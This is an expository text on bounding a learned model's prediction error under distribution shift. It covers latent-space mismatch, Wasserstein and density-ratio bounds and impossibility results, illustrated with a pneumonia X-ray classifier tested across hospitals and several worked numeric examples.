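# Bounding prediction error under distribution shift when a learned representation does not fit the test domain

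## The setting and the terms it needs

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model learns from and the data it is later used on. Standard learning theory assumes that both come from the same distribution. When they do not, researchers call the training distribution the source domain, S, and the distribution the model is later used on the target domain, T. In practical work, called domain adaptation, researchers look for training methods that carry over from S to T, and in theoretical work they study how large the error on T can become.

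Many current models predict in two steps. An encoder turns the input x into a shorter list of numbers, the latent z, and a head turns z into a prediction. Training fits both parts to S. If either part fits T badly, the misfit causes error in the predictions. A bound is a mathematical upper limit on this error.

### A pneumonia classifier at two hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them at others. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels, about 50,000 values. A standard image network, DenseNet-121, with an extra layer on top, condensed those values into 15 numbers (the latent), and the output layer turned these into a probability of pneumonia.

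The network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital reached an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai films and 0.717 on films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing.) The AUC of the network trained at the NIH fell from 0.750 on NIH films to 0.695 on Mount Sinai films. Neither network did significantly worse at a third hospital system, in Indiana, but that dataset held only 39 pneumonia cases, so a moderate drop could easily have gone undetected.

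Some notation makes this exact. Write φ for the encoder and h for the head, so that z = φ(x) and the prediction is h(φ(x)). A loss function ℓ scores each prediction against the true label y; the zero-one loss, for instance, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The source risk R_S is the average loss over pairs (x, y) drawn from S, and the target risk R_T is the same average over T:

R_S = E_S[ℓ(h(φ(x)), y)]  and  R_T = E_T[ℓ(h(φ(x)), y)].

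With the zero-one loss, risk is the error rate. An encoder may be random. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) defines the encoder as a conditional distribution of z given x and requires the same encoder in every domain, so the latent distribution can differ between S and T only because the input distributions differ.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the rule from input to label, P(y | x), stays fixed. Mount Sinai patients averaged 63 years old and NIH patients 47. Most Mount Sinai films also came from portable machines, which are used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. These differences are covariate shift if the correct diagnosis for any given film is the same at both sites.

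Under label shift, the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. If nothing else had changed, the odds of pneumonia given a particular film would have fallen by a factor of about 43, and a film with a 50% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai would have had a 2.3% chance at the NIH. But a pure label shift does not change the AUC, because the AUC compares sick patients with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each. The fall from 0.802 to 0.717 must therefore have another cause.

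Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). Zech and colleagues report an example. Their labelling software at Mount Sinai counted a film as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal standard than the one used for the NIH or Indiana labels. The same film could be labelled positive at one hospital and negative at another, and no classifier that uses only the film can be right at both.

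Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, put covariate and concept shift on one scale. Let t be a variable that records whether an example belongs to the training or the test data. The mutual information I(xy; t), the amount that an example gives away about which set it came from, splits exactly:

I(xy; t) = I(x; t) + I(y; t | x).

I(x; t) measures covariate shift, and I(y; t | x) measures concept shift. Label shift has no separate term. It usually changes both P(x) and P(y | x), so it contributes to both terms.

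### How the encoder can turn covariate shift into concept shift

Much of the theory assumes covariate shift, which looks like the mildest of these changes. But the head predicts y from z alone, so the relevant distribution is P(y | z), which may change even though P(y | x) does not.

Suppose that type A films show faint pneumonia, type B films show healthy lungs of similar texture, and shrinking the images erases the detail that separates them. The encoder maps both types to the same latent, z₀. Type A makes up 90% of the films at z₀ in the source domain and 20% in the target domain. A film's type determines its label in both domains, so P(y | x) is the same, but P_S(pneumonia | z₀) is 0.9 and P_T(pneumonia | z₀) is 0.2. The best head for the source predicts pneumonia at z₀, so it is wrong on 10% of the source films there and 80% of the target films.

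Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write the general formula. P_T(y | z) is the average of P(y | x) over all inputs x that share the latent z, weighted by how common each is under T:

P_T(y | z) = ∫ P(y | x) P_T(x) dx ÷ ∫ P_T(x) dx, with both integrals over the x for which φ(x) = z.

P_S(y | z) uses the weights of S instead. Different weights on inputs with different labels give different averages, and the result is latent concept shift. Johansson and colleagues conclude that P_S(y | z) and P_T(y | z) agree for general S and T only if φ is invertible, meaning that it merges no inputs. For a given labelling rule, invertibility is not necessary, because an encoder that merges only inputs with the same P(y | x) gives the same average under any weights. Statisticians call such a representation sufficient. *Class Prior Estimation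 under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that even an insufficient representation may inherit covariate shift for some target distributions, though not for all.

Discarding information can also help. Federici and colleagues give an example with a two-part input in which P(y | x) shifts when both parts are present. Dropping one part removes the shift, but dropping the other may make it worse. We cannot tell from source data alone which part an encoder has dropped.

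### Three kinds of latent mismatch

**The encoder is inaccurate on target inputs.** Mount Sinai's archive stored the emergency department's portable films in an inverted colour scheme, with air in white. If an encoder had been fitted only to ordinary films, nothing in its training would have led it to place an inverted film near ordinary films of the same disease. The damage can be expressed as lost information. Federici and colleagues show that the test error, measured as a divergence between true and predicted label probabilities, is at most the predictive information that the encoder destroys on test inputs plus the error that the head makes given z. A better head can reduce only the second term. If some reference encoder φ* does fit the target, the damage can also be measured as the average distance between φ(x) and φ*(x) over target inputs.

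**The latent distribution moves.** The encoder may treat every input properly, but the target inputs land in different proportions, or in regions of latent space where the head had little training data. An X-ray test in *NeuroPlast*, a paper on a new component for neural networks, looks like a case of this. A classifier trained on children's films from Guangzhou fell from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on films from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases, but it correctly classified only 59.4% of the healthy lungs. Its AUC was 0.949, so it still mostly ranked pneumonia films above healthy ones, but the scores of many healthy films had crossed the decision threshold.

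Movement in the latent space can be harmless. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) took two public X-ray classifiers with 1,024-number latents and a linear head, and moved the latents in directions that the head multiplies by zero. A statistical test on the latents detected all six of these interventions, but none of the model's 18 outputs changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Under ordinary distortions such as blur and noise, about 87% of the squared movement at the median condition lay in directions with no effect on the five diagnoses under study. A large latent distance is therefore weak evidence of a large error unless one also knows how much the movement changes the head's outputs.

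**The learned prior is wrong.** Some models learn a distribution over hidden variables, or over whole tasks, and combine it with each new input. Zech's networks had no explicit prior, but they behaved as if they had one. A network trained to identify the hospital from the film was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films, and ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital. With 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network had evidently learned which hospitals have sick patients, which was of no use in Indiana.

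All three can occur in a single deployment. They are worth separating because each requires a different distance in a bound: between encoders, between latent distributions, or between the fitted prior and the right one.

### Distances, with numbers

In this example, the latent z is either 0 or 2. Under S, each value has probability 0.5. Under T, the value 0 has probability 0.2 and the value 2 has probability 0.8. The head is h(z) = 0.4z.

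| Quantity | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant L | largest factor by which a function stretches the distance between two inputs | the head turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 0.8, so L = 0.4 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance, W1 | least average distance over which probability mass must move to turn S into T | a mass of 0.3 moves 2 units, so W1 = 0.6 |
| Total variation, TV | largest difference between the probabilities that S and T give to the same event | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
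| Density ratio, w(z) | probability under T divided by probability under S | 0.4 at z = 0 and 1.6 at z = 2 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(T‖S) | average under T of the logarithm of the density ratio | 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.8 ln 1.6 ≈ 0.19 |

Of these distances, only W1 depends on how far apart the points lie. Rescaling the latent so that its values are 0 and 20 increases W1 tenfold to 6 but leaves TV, KL and the density ratio unchanged. The head must then become 0.04z to give the same predictions, so L shrinks tenfold. L and W1 therefore mean little separately, and the bound uses their product, which the rescaling does not change.

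TV and KL are both f-divergences, which *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) defines as averages of a convex function of the density ratio. KL is not symmetric (here KL(S‖T) is about 0.22), and KL(T‖S) is infinite if T gives positive probability to a point that S never produces. The density ratio is undefined at such a point because its denominator is zero. Overlap rules out such points by requiring that whatever can occur under T can also occur under S.

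### What a bound is, and when it is useless

A bound on the target risk R_T is an upper limit that holds for every pair of domains satisfying its assumptions, including the least favourable pair. According to Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, most bounds combine the error measured on the source sample, a measure of the shift between domains, and an allowance for the finite size of the sample. If these are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.04 and the bound adds them, the error rate on the target is at most 19%.

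If the shift term were 1.2 instead, the total would be 1.29. This bound would be vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. In the tests that Breitholtz and Johansson ran on neural networks, every bound was vacuous until they tightened the allowance for sample size. A ceiling of 0.6 on the error rate for a two-way choice is not strictly vacuous, though random guessing would have an average error of 0.5.

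A bound can also contain a term that nobody can estimate. The standard example is the joint optimal error λ, the smallest sum of source and target error that any one predictor in the model class can reach. Computing λ requires target labels, and anyone with enough of those could measure R_T directly. Other terms can be estimated in principle but require too much computation. Several classical distances are defined as the largest disagreement between any two predictors in the class. For neural networks, nobody can search the whole class, and a partial search may give too low a value, so the true error can exceed the computed bound. Assumptions can also be impossible to verify. For example, no statistical test can confirm covariate shift without target labels.

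### Why the two domains need a link

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. Their construction can be shown with twelve points on a line, spaced evenly between 0 and 1 at steps of 2/23, or about 0.087. Every other point belongs to the source domain and is labelled 0, and the remaining six points form the target domain. Because the two sets interleave, W1 is 0.087, and no interval on the line differs in probability between them by more than 1/6. Using more points can make both numbers arbitrarily small.

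Suppose all six target points have the label 1 in one possible world and the label 0 in another. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because the domains share no points and so no point changes its label. The source labels and the unlabelled target inputs are also the same in both, so any classifier must give the same answers in either world. If it labels four target points 1 and two 0, its error is 2/6 in the first world and 4/6 in the second. The two errors always add up to 1, so the error is at least one half in at least one of the worlds. Ben-David and colleagues extend the argument to every learning algorithm and every sample size. Covariate shift does not guarantee a low target error when combined with only similar input distributions or only a small λ. Similar input distributions and a small λ are sufficient together, but nobody can observe λ.

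The two sets of points are disjoint (their TV is 1), but the difficulty would remain for finite samples even if they overlapped. Each missing point could have a positive probability under S that is too small for it to turn up in the sample. With overlap and unlimited source data, the labels would become identifiable. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that even under very strong assumptions the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

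Dong and colleagues object to this style of argument because worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare cases. They assume instead that the source, the target and the labelling rule are drawn together from a distribution over tasks, which the learner knows, and they judge the learner by its average error. If that distribution gives the all-1 world a probability of 0.9, the best rule labels every target point 1 and errs 10% of the time on average. The impossibility disappears only because the distribution over tasks now links the domains. If the learner had fitted that distribution to unrepresentative tasks, and the true probability of the all-1 world were 0.3, the same rule would err 70% of the time on average.

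Smoothness is another possible link. In the twelve-point example, the labelling rule in the world with target labels of 1 must jump from 0 to 1 within a step of 2/23, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 11.5. Assuming a constant of at most 2 rules that world out.

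## From a shifted latent distribution to a bound on output error

Smoothness relates source error to target error because it limits how much a function can change over a given distance. If the target latents lie close to the source latents, and neither the head nor the correct label changes quickly between them, the error cannot change quickly either.

### One misplaced input

Suppose a reference encoder φ* would place an input x at the right latent, and the trained encoder φ places it a distance e away. By the definition of the head's Lipschitz constant L_h,

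|h(φ(x)) − h(φ*(x))| ≤ L_h · e.

For the head h(z) = 0.4z, an encoder error of 0.5 changes the prediction by 0.2. Under the absolute loss |h(z) − y|, averaging over target inputs shows that the target risk with the inaccurate encoder φ exceeds the risk with φ* by at most L_h times the average encoder error on T.

When the latent has several dimensions, this inequality is usually loose. For example, a linear head with weights (0.3, 0.4) has L_h = 0.5, the length of its weight vector. Moving the latent one unit in the direction (0.6, 0.8) changes the prediction by 0.5, but moving it one unit in the direction (0.8, −0.6) doesn't change the prediction. Badea and colleagues chose directions of the second kind to move their X-ray latents without changing the outputs.

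A Lipschitz constant also depends on the choice of distance. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (Nikolentzos and Skianis, 2025) studies networks whose input is a set of vectors, such as points on the surface of a 3D object. These networks encode each vector, merge the results by taking their mean or maximum, and pass the merged vector to a head. The mean has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the earth mover's distance, which is W1 between two sets. The maximum has no finite constant under that distance but has one under the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between a vector in either set and its nearest neighbour in the other.

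In their tests, adding one extreme point to each 3D object lowered the mean network's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points and the maximum network's by 20.1. Adding a little noise to every word vector in a set of film reviews lowered the mean network's accuracy by 13.6 points and the maximum network's by 4.8. A bound must therefore use the same distance for the Lipschitz constant and for W1, and it is informative only if the shift is small in that distance.

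### From one input to a distribution

When a whole latent distribution moves, a transport plan describes the movement. It pairs source latents z with target latents z′ and gives each pair a share of the probability, so that the pairs together make up both distributions. If a function g has Lipschitz constant L, then under any plan

E_T[g] − E_S[g] = E_pairs[g(z′) − g(z)] ≤ L · E_pairs[distance from z to z′].

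The cheapest plan turns the right-hand side into L · W1, by the definition of W1. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality theorem adds that some function makes the two sides equal:

W1(S, T) = the largest value of E_T[g] − E_S[g] over all g with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

The earlier example with latents at 0 and 2 is such a case. W1 is 0.6, h(z) = 0.4z, and the average prediction rises from 0.40 to 0.64, an increase of exactly L_h · W1 = 0.24.

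### Adding the correct labels

The error depends on the correct labels as well as the predictions. Suppose the latent determines the label, by a rule f_S in the source domain and f_T in the target domain, and let L_f be the Lipschitz constant of f_S. Three steps lead from the source risk to the target risk.

1. Replace the target rule with the source rule. At every latent, |h − f_T| ≤ |h − f_S| + |f_S − f_T|, so R_T ≤ E_T|h(z) − f_S(z)| + E_T|f_S(z) − f_T(z)|.
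2. Find the Lipschitz constant of the error g(z) = |h(z) − f_S(z)|. Over a distance d, the head changes by at most L_h · d and the rule by at most L_f · d. If they change in opposite directions, the changes add up, so the constant of g is at most L_h + L_f.
3. Apply the duality theorem to g. This gives E_T[g] ≤ E_S[g] + (L_h + L_f) · W1, and E_S[g] is the source risk.

Together,

R_T ≤ R_S + (L_h + L_f) · W1(latents of S, latents of T) + E_T|f_S(z) − f_T(z)|.

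The last term is the average change in the latent labelling rule over the target latents. It requires a value of f_S even at latents that never occur under S. Any extension of f_S that keeps the constant L_f gives a valid bound, and the extension closest to f_T gives the tightest one.

The bound also holds when the latent does not determine the label, as when an encoder merges inputs with different labels. For labels 0 and 1 and predictions between them, f(z) becomes the probability p of label 1 given z. The expected loss at z is then h + p − 2hp, which changes by at most the sum of the absolute changes in h and p, so the same three steps still work. The last term now measures latent concept shift. For the pneumonia films that the encoder merges at z₀, p is 0.9 in the source domain and 0.2 in the target domain. If the encoder maps all films to z₀, W1 is zero, and a head that predicts 1 has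 a source risk of 0.1. The bound is 0.1 + 0 + 0.7 = 0.8, which equals the target risk.

Other losses change the constant. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) uses a single constant β, the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the example, and bounds the difference between the risks in the two domains by β times the Wasserstein distance. For squared loss with values between 0 and 1, the constants above double. Logarithmic loss has no finite constant because it grows without limit as the predicted probability of the correct label approaches zero. A floor of 0.01 on the predicted probabilities makes the constant finite but multiplies L_h by 100.

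### From input distance to latent distance

If we know only how far apart the inputs are, the encoder's Lipschitz constant L_φ supplies the missing step. Take the cheapest transport plan for the inputs and pass both members of each pair through the encoder. The latents of each pair are at most L_φ times as far apart as the inputs were, and these new pairs form a transport plan for the latents. The cheapest latent plan can only cost less, so

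W1(latents of S, latents of T) ≤ L_φ · W1(inputs of S, inputs of T).

Chong and Feng (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Generative Learning via Latent Space Distribution Matching*, take the same step in the opposite direction, from latents to generated outputs. Their decoder has Lipschitz constant K and produces an output for a given condition, such as an image for a label. The W1 distance between joint distributions of condition and output is at most max(1, K) times the distance between the corresponding joint distributions of condition and latent. The bound includes the 1 because the condition passes through unchanged.

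The inequality can be very loose. Suppose an input has two parts, a and b, and the encoder computes z = 10a, so L_φ is 10. If only b shifts, by one unit, the input distance is 1 and the upper bound on the latent distance is 10, but the actual latent distance is 0.

A small L_φ does not guarantee a small bound either, because compressing the latent space reduces W1 but increases L_f. Suppose two inputs lie 1 apart and have the labels 0 and 1. If the encoder puts their latents 0.1 apart, the latent labelling rule must rise from 0 to 1 over that distance, so L_f is at least 10.

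### A worked example

Let the source latents be uniform on [0, 1], the target latents uniform on [1, 2], and the head h(z) = z. The correct label is z for z ≤ 1 and 1 for z > 1. The source risk is zero. On the target, the prediction exceeds the label by z − 1, so the target risk is 0.5.

The head and the true labelling rule both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. W1 is also 1, since no transport plan moves the latents a smaller average distance than shifting each one unit to the right. The labelling rule is the same in both domains, so the bound is 0 + (1 + 1) · 1 + 0 = 2, four times the actual error.

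A third of this gap arises because the true function is not the worst case. The source data would look the same if the true function were 2 − z beyond z = 1. The head's error there would then be 2(z − 1), which averages 1. No true function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can produce a larger error, because the label is 1 at z = 1 and cannot fall faster than 1 per unit of z.

The other two thirds are due to the transport plan, which moves every latent by a full unit. But the head is correct at every source latent, so its error can start to grow only at z = 1. The relevant distance is from each target latent to the nearest source latent, which averages 0.5. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) proves a bound of this form for predictors that fit every labelled point, and shows that it is at least as tight as the transport version. Here it gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals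 the error under the worst possible truth. This refinement needs a perfect fit, however. If we know only that the source risk averages 0.05, we do not know the error at the source points closest to the target.

Some problems have neither kind of slack. Suppose all the source probability is at z = 1, all the target probability is at z = 2, and the correct label is 2 − z. W1 is still 1 and the source risk is still zero, but at z = 2 the head predicts 2 and the correct label is 0. The target risk is therefore 2, which equals the bound. So no smaller bound can hold for every problem with the same source risk, Lipschitz constants and W1.

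### Three published versions

The main published versions differ in what they assume about the true labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (Redko, Habrard and Sebban, 2016) gave the first bound for domain adaptation based on the Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) replaced its assumptions with an ordinary Lipschitz condition on the predictors. *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation* (Courty, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) transported inputs and labels together. The table omits the sample-size terms and gives the bound of Courty and colleagues for the absolute loss.

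| Version | Limit on the target risk | Assumption about the predictor | Assumption about the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redko and colleagues | R_S + W1 + λ | it lies in the unit ball of a kernel function space | it lies in the same ball, but may differ between domains |
| Shen and colleagues | R_S + 2K · W1 + λ | every predictor in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at most K | one rule serves both domains, with no limit on its steepness |
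| Courty and colleagues | joint W1 + R_S(f*) + R_T(f*) + M · p(s) | it belongs to the chosen class | some rule f* has a low error in both domains and is rarely steep between paired points |

The bound of Redko and colleagues has no explicit Lipschitz constant because they assume that the loss has a norm of at most 1 in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This is a space of functions built from a similarity score between inputs, which also defines the distance between them. A function with norm N changes between two points by at most N times their distance, so the norm acts as a Lipschitz constant. Wan, Mu and Kaski (2026), in *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS*, object that this assumption hides how the complexity of the predictor affects the error, and they keep the norm as an explicit factor in front of W1.

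The bound of Wan and colleagues does not need λ, the term for a poor joint fit, because they assume that both domains share one labelling rule and that this rule belongs to the same function space as the predictor. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) also bounds the excess target risk without λ, using only a Wasserstein distance between samples and a term for sampling error.

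Redko and colleagues allow for sampling error with a term that shrinks as the inverse square root of each sample size. But the theorem behind this term applies only above a minimum sample size that grows exponentially with the dimension. For a 15-dimensional latent and an accuracy of 0.1 in W1, the minimum exceeds 10¹⁷ times a constant that depends on the distribution.

Shen and colleagues avoid any assumption about how steep the true function is by comparing the predictor h with h*, the predictor that has the smallest combined error on S and T. Both have a Lipschitz constant of at most K, so |h − h*| has a constant of at most 2K, and by duality its mean differs between S and T by at most 2K · W1. Applying the triangle inequality twice then replaces h* with the true function and adds λ, the sum of the errors of h* on S and T. This bound can be looser than the one from the direct route. For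 the pneumonia films merged at z₀, the best joint prediction is 1, with errors of 0.1 and 0.8, so λ is 0.9. The bound is 0.1 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.0, while the actual target risk is 0.8.

The same theorem led Shen and colleagues to a training method. A second network, the critic, is trained to find the 1-Lipschitz function that best separates the source latents from the target latents, which by duality estimates W1, and the encoder is trained to reduce this estimate. Average accuracy rose from 77.8% without adaptation to 82.4% across twelve transfers between categories of Amazon product reviews, and from 85.4% to 92.7% across twelve transfers between image collections. These gains are weak evidence for W1 in particular, because the best rival method in each case, which reduced a different measure of distance, reached 82.2% on the reviews and 92.0% on the images.

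Nikolentzos and Skianis tested more directly whether W1 tracks error. They sorted 2,000 film reviews by length into ten groups, trained on the shortest or the longest group, and measured accuracy on all ten. The correlation between W1 and the fall in accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.94. But they rescaled W1 to match the largest fall, so the result tests the shape of the relation but not the size of the bound. W1 and the fall in accuracy may also have grown together simply because the reviews differed more in length.

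Courty and colleagues let the transport plan take labels into account. They score each pairing of a source example (x, y) with a target input x′ as s times the distance from x to x′, plus the loss between y and the prediction at x′, which they use in place of the missing target label. The joint W1 in the table is the smallest average score over all transport plans. It already includes the fit to the source labels, so R_S(h) does not appear separately.

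Their condition on the true rule f* is probabilistic. For a slope limit s, p(s) is the probability that f* changes by more than s times the distance between two paired points. M is the largest difference between any two values of f*. If f* ranges from 0 to 1 and exceeds the limit in 2% of the pairs, those pairs add only 0.02 to the bound, however steep f* is between them. Raising s makes violations rarer but increases the transport term in the bound.

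In the interval example, this reduces the bound from 2 to 1.5. If each source latent z is paired with its mirror image, 2 − z, the average distance is still 1, but the truth changes by 1 − z over a distance of 2 − 2z, so s = 0.5 is enough for every pair. The distance part of the cost then averages 0.5 and the loss part averages 1. However, choosing s = 0.5 safely requires knowing that the truth flattens beyond z = 1, which cannot be learned from the source data.

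As a training method, joint transport raised the average accuracy on twelve image transfers from 83.9% to 89.0%. Its advantage over two earlier transport methods, which reached 86.0% and 87.0%, was not statistically significant.

### Why a smooth predictor is not enough

In the earlier example of twelve interleaved points, when the target labels are 1, a head that always predicts 0 has L_h = 0, source risk 0 and target risk 1. W1 is 2/23 and L_f is 23/2, so their product is 1 and the bound is exact. The whole bound comes from the term for the true labeling function, L_f W1.

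In Shen and colleagues' version, the steepness of the truth appears in λ. A predictor with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 can rise by at most 4/23, or about 0.17, between neighbouring points, so the best joint predictor has a combined error of about 0.83. The bound is 0 + 0.35 + 0.83 = 1.18, which is vacuous. The probabilistic condition does not help either, because the truth jumps between every pair of neighbouring points, so p(s) is 1 for any s below 11.5.

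Many training methods make the head smoother, for instance by penalising large weights. This reduces L_h but not L_f, so the bound never falls below L_f · W1. We can compute an upper limit on L_h over the whole latent space from the head's weights, though the limit may be large. We can't do the same for L_f, because we have only labelled source examples of the true function. These show how steep it is between source points, but not between the source and the target.

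### Weaker forms of smoothness

A global Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, even in regions with no data. Some common components have no finite global constant. Nikolentzos and Skianis prove this for certain attention mechanisms, which average vectors using weights that depend on the vectors themselves. These mechanisms have a finite constant if the number of vectors is fixed and their size is bounded.

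The derivation needs only the slopes between paired latents, so one can replace L · W1 with the average of slope times distance over the pairs of a transport plan. For the head h(z) = z² and the two intervals from the worked example, the steepest slope on [0, 2] is 4, so L_h · W1 is 4. The slope between z and z + 1 is 2z + 1, which averages 2 over the source latents. Since each pair is a distance 1 apart, the refined bound is 2, which is exactly how much the average prediction rises, from 1/3 to 7/3. The same refinement is valid for the truth, but applying it again requires knowing the truth at the target latents.

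Hölder smoothness allows functions that are infinitely steep at some points. A function is Hölder smooth with exponent a, between 0 and 1, if its change over a distance d is at most C · dᵃ for some constant C. The square root has an infinite slope at zero but satisfies this condition with a = 0.5 and C = 1. Because dᵃ is a concave function of d, its average over the pairs is at most the average distance raised to the power a. If the head is Lipschitz and the truth is only Hölder smooth, the bound becomes

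R_T ≤ R_S + L_h · W1 + C · W1ᵃ + E_T|f_S(z) − f_T(z)|.

With L_h = C = 1, a = 0.5 and W1 = 0.01, the head contributes 0.01 and the truth 0.1. Reducing W1 a hundredfold reduces the truth's contribution only tenfold. Wan and colleagues obtain a similar square-root rate for graphs. They assume that hidden variables generate each graph in a dataset, and their upper bound on the distance between the source and target graphs grows with the square root of the distance between the hidden variables.

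### Why classification error needs a margin

A classifier usually turns a score into a class by comparing it with a threshold, and the zero-one loss jumps at that threshold. Let the head be h(z) = z with a threshold of 0.5, and let the correct label be 0 everywhere. If all source latents are at 0.49 and all target latents are at 0.51, W1 is 0.02, but the error rate rises from 0 to 1. Because of the jump, the zero-one loss has no Lipschitz constant. The absolute error of the score rises only from 0.49 to 0.51, which is within the bound.

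Shen and colleagues say their goal is a low probability of choosing the wrong class, but their theorem bounds the average absolute error of a score between 0 and 1. With labels 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5, every wrong decision has an absolute error of at least 0.5, so the error rate is at most twice the average absolute error. In the example just given, this gives a bound of 1.02, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

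A surrogate loss with a margin can do better. It costs 1 when the score is on the wrong side of the threshold, falls in a straight line as the score moves to the correct side, and reaches 0 at a distance γ from the threshold. This loss is never below the zero-one loss, and it changes with the score at a rate of at most 1/γ. If the labelling rule is the same in both domains, the earlier steps give

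error rate on T ≤ margin loss on S + (L_h/γ + L_f) · W1.

When the latent determines the class, the true labels also need a margin, because L_f is finite only if there is a gap between the two classes. A gap of m gives L_f = 1/m. Suppose L_h is 1, the gap is 0.5, W1 is 0.02, and the margin loss on S is 0.05 at γ = 0.25. The error rate on T is then at most 0.05 + (4 + 2) × 0.02 = 0.17. Reducing γ to 0.05 can only lower the margin loss, but it increases the second term from 0.12 to 0.44.

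Another option is to use the discrete metric, under which any two different points are 1 apart, so every loss between 0 and 1, including the zero-one loss, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. As *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* points out, the Wasserstein distance then equals the total variation. The drawback is that this metric treats 0.49 and 0.51 as being as far apart as 0 and 1. Redko and colleagues note that the ordinary W1 is at most the diameter of the space times the total variation, so it can be small even when the total variation is at its maximum of 1.

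## Bounds that do not assume smoothness

The Wasserstein bound depends on L_f, the steepness of the true labelling rule, which cannot be determined from source data alone. If every input that occurs under T also occurs under S, another argument works without L_f, because the source risk already includes the errors on those inputs. Only the frequencies of those inputs differ between S and T.

### The density-ratio bound

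Let κ be the smallest number for which

P_T(A) ≤ κ · P_S(A) for every event A.

No event is then more than κ times as likely under T as under S, so the density ratio w never exceeds κ. Under covariate shift, any non-negative loss satisfies

R_T = E_S[w(x) · loss] ≤ κ · R_S.

The equality holds because multiplying the source density by w gives the target density. Replacing w with its largest value gives the inequality. The same argument applies to a learned prior over tasks if κ compares the true prior with the fitted one.

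Suppose the source distribution S is uniform on [0, 1] and the target distribution T is uniform on [0.5, 1]. The ratio of target density to source density is 2 on the upper half of the source interval and 0 on the lower half, so its maximum, κ, is 2. A classifier with a source error of 5% therefore has a target error of at most 10%, however many jumps the labelling rule has. The target error reaches 10% if all the classifier's errors lie above 0.5.

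If κ is finite, a predictor with zero source risk also has zero target risk, because κ multiplies the source risk. The Wasserstein bound instead adds its shift term to the source risk, so it stays above zero even when the source risk is zero.

If the target moves to [1, 2], κ becomes infinite, while W1 is only 1. κ can also be small when W1 is large, because κ does not depend on distance. If S puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1,000, and T puts a quarter at 0 and three quarters at 1,000, then κ is 1.5 and W1 is 250.

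For raw images, κ can be very large. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital a film came from. The probability that it classifies a film as coming from the NIH is above 0.999 for NIH films and below 0.001 for Mount Sinai films, so κ is at least 999 when Mount Sinai is the source and the NIH is the target. The bound is then vacuous unless the source error is below about 0.1%.

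### Averaging the ratio instead of taking its maximum

A single region with a high ratio determines κ, however rare that region is. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, gives the example of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 0.05. They are almost identical, but the ratio of their densities grows without limit in the tail, so κ is infinite.

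The chi-square divergence, χ² = E_S[(w − 1)²], is the variance of the ratio under S. It gives a bound in two steps. First, since w averages 1 under S,

R_T − R_S = E_S[(w − 1) · loss] = E_S[(w − 1) · (loss − R_S)].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. For the zero-one loss, the variance is R_S(1 − R_S), so

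R_T ≤ R_S + √(χ² · R_S · (1 − R_S)).

For the two normal distributions χ² is about 0.0025, and a source error of 5% gives a target error of at most 6.1%.

The table applies both bounds to a classifier with a source error of 0.05. The last column gives the exact worst case, which occurs when the classifier's errors fall on the 5% of source inputs with the highest ratios.

| Source and target | κ | χ² | κ · R_S | Chi-square bound | Largest possible R_T |
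|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform on [0, 1] and on [0.5, 1] | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| one event rises from probability 0.005 to 0.1; all else shrinks evenly | 20 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| densities e^(−x) and x · e^(−x), for x > 0 | infinite | 1 | infinite | 0.27 | 0.20 |
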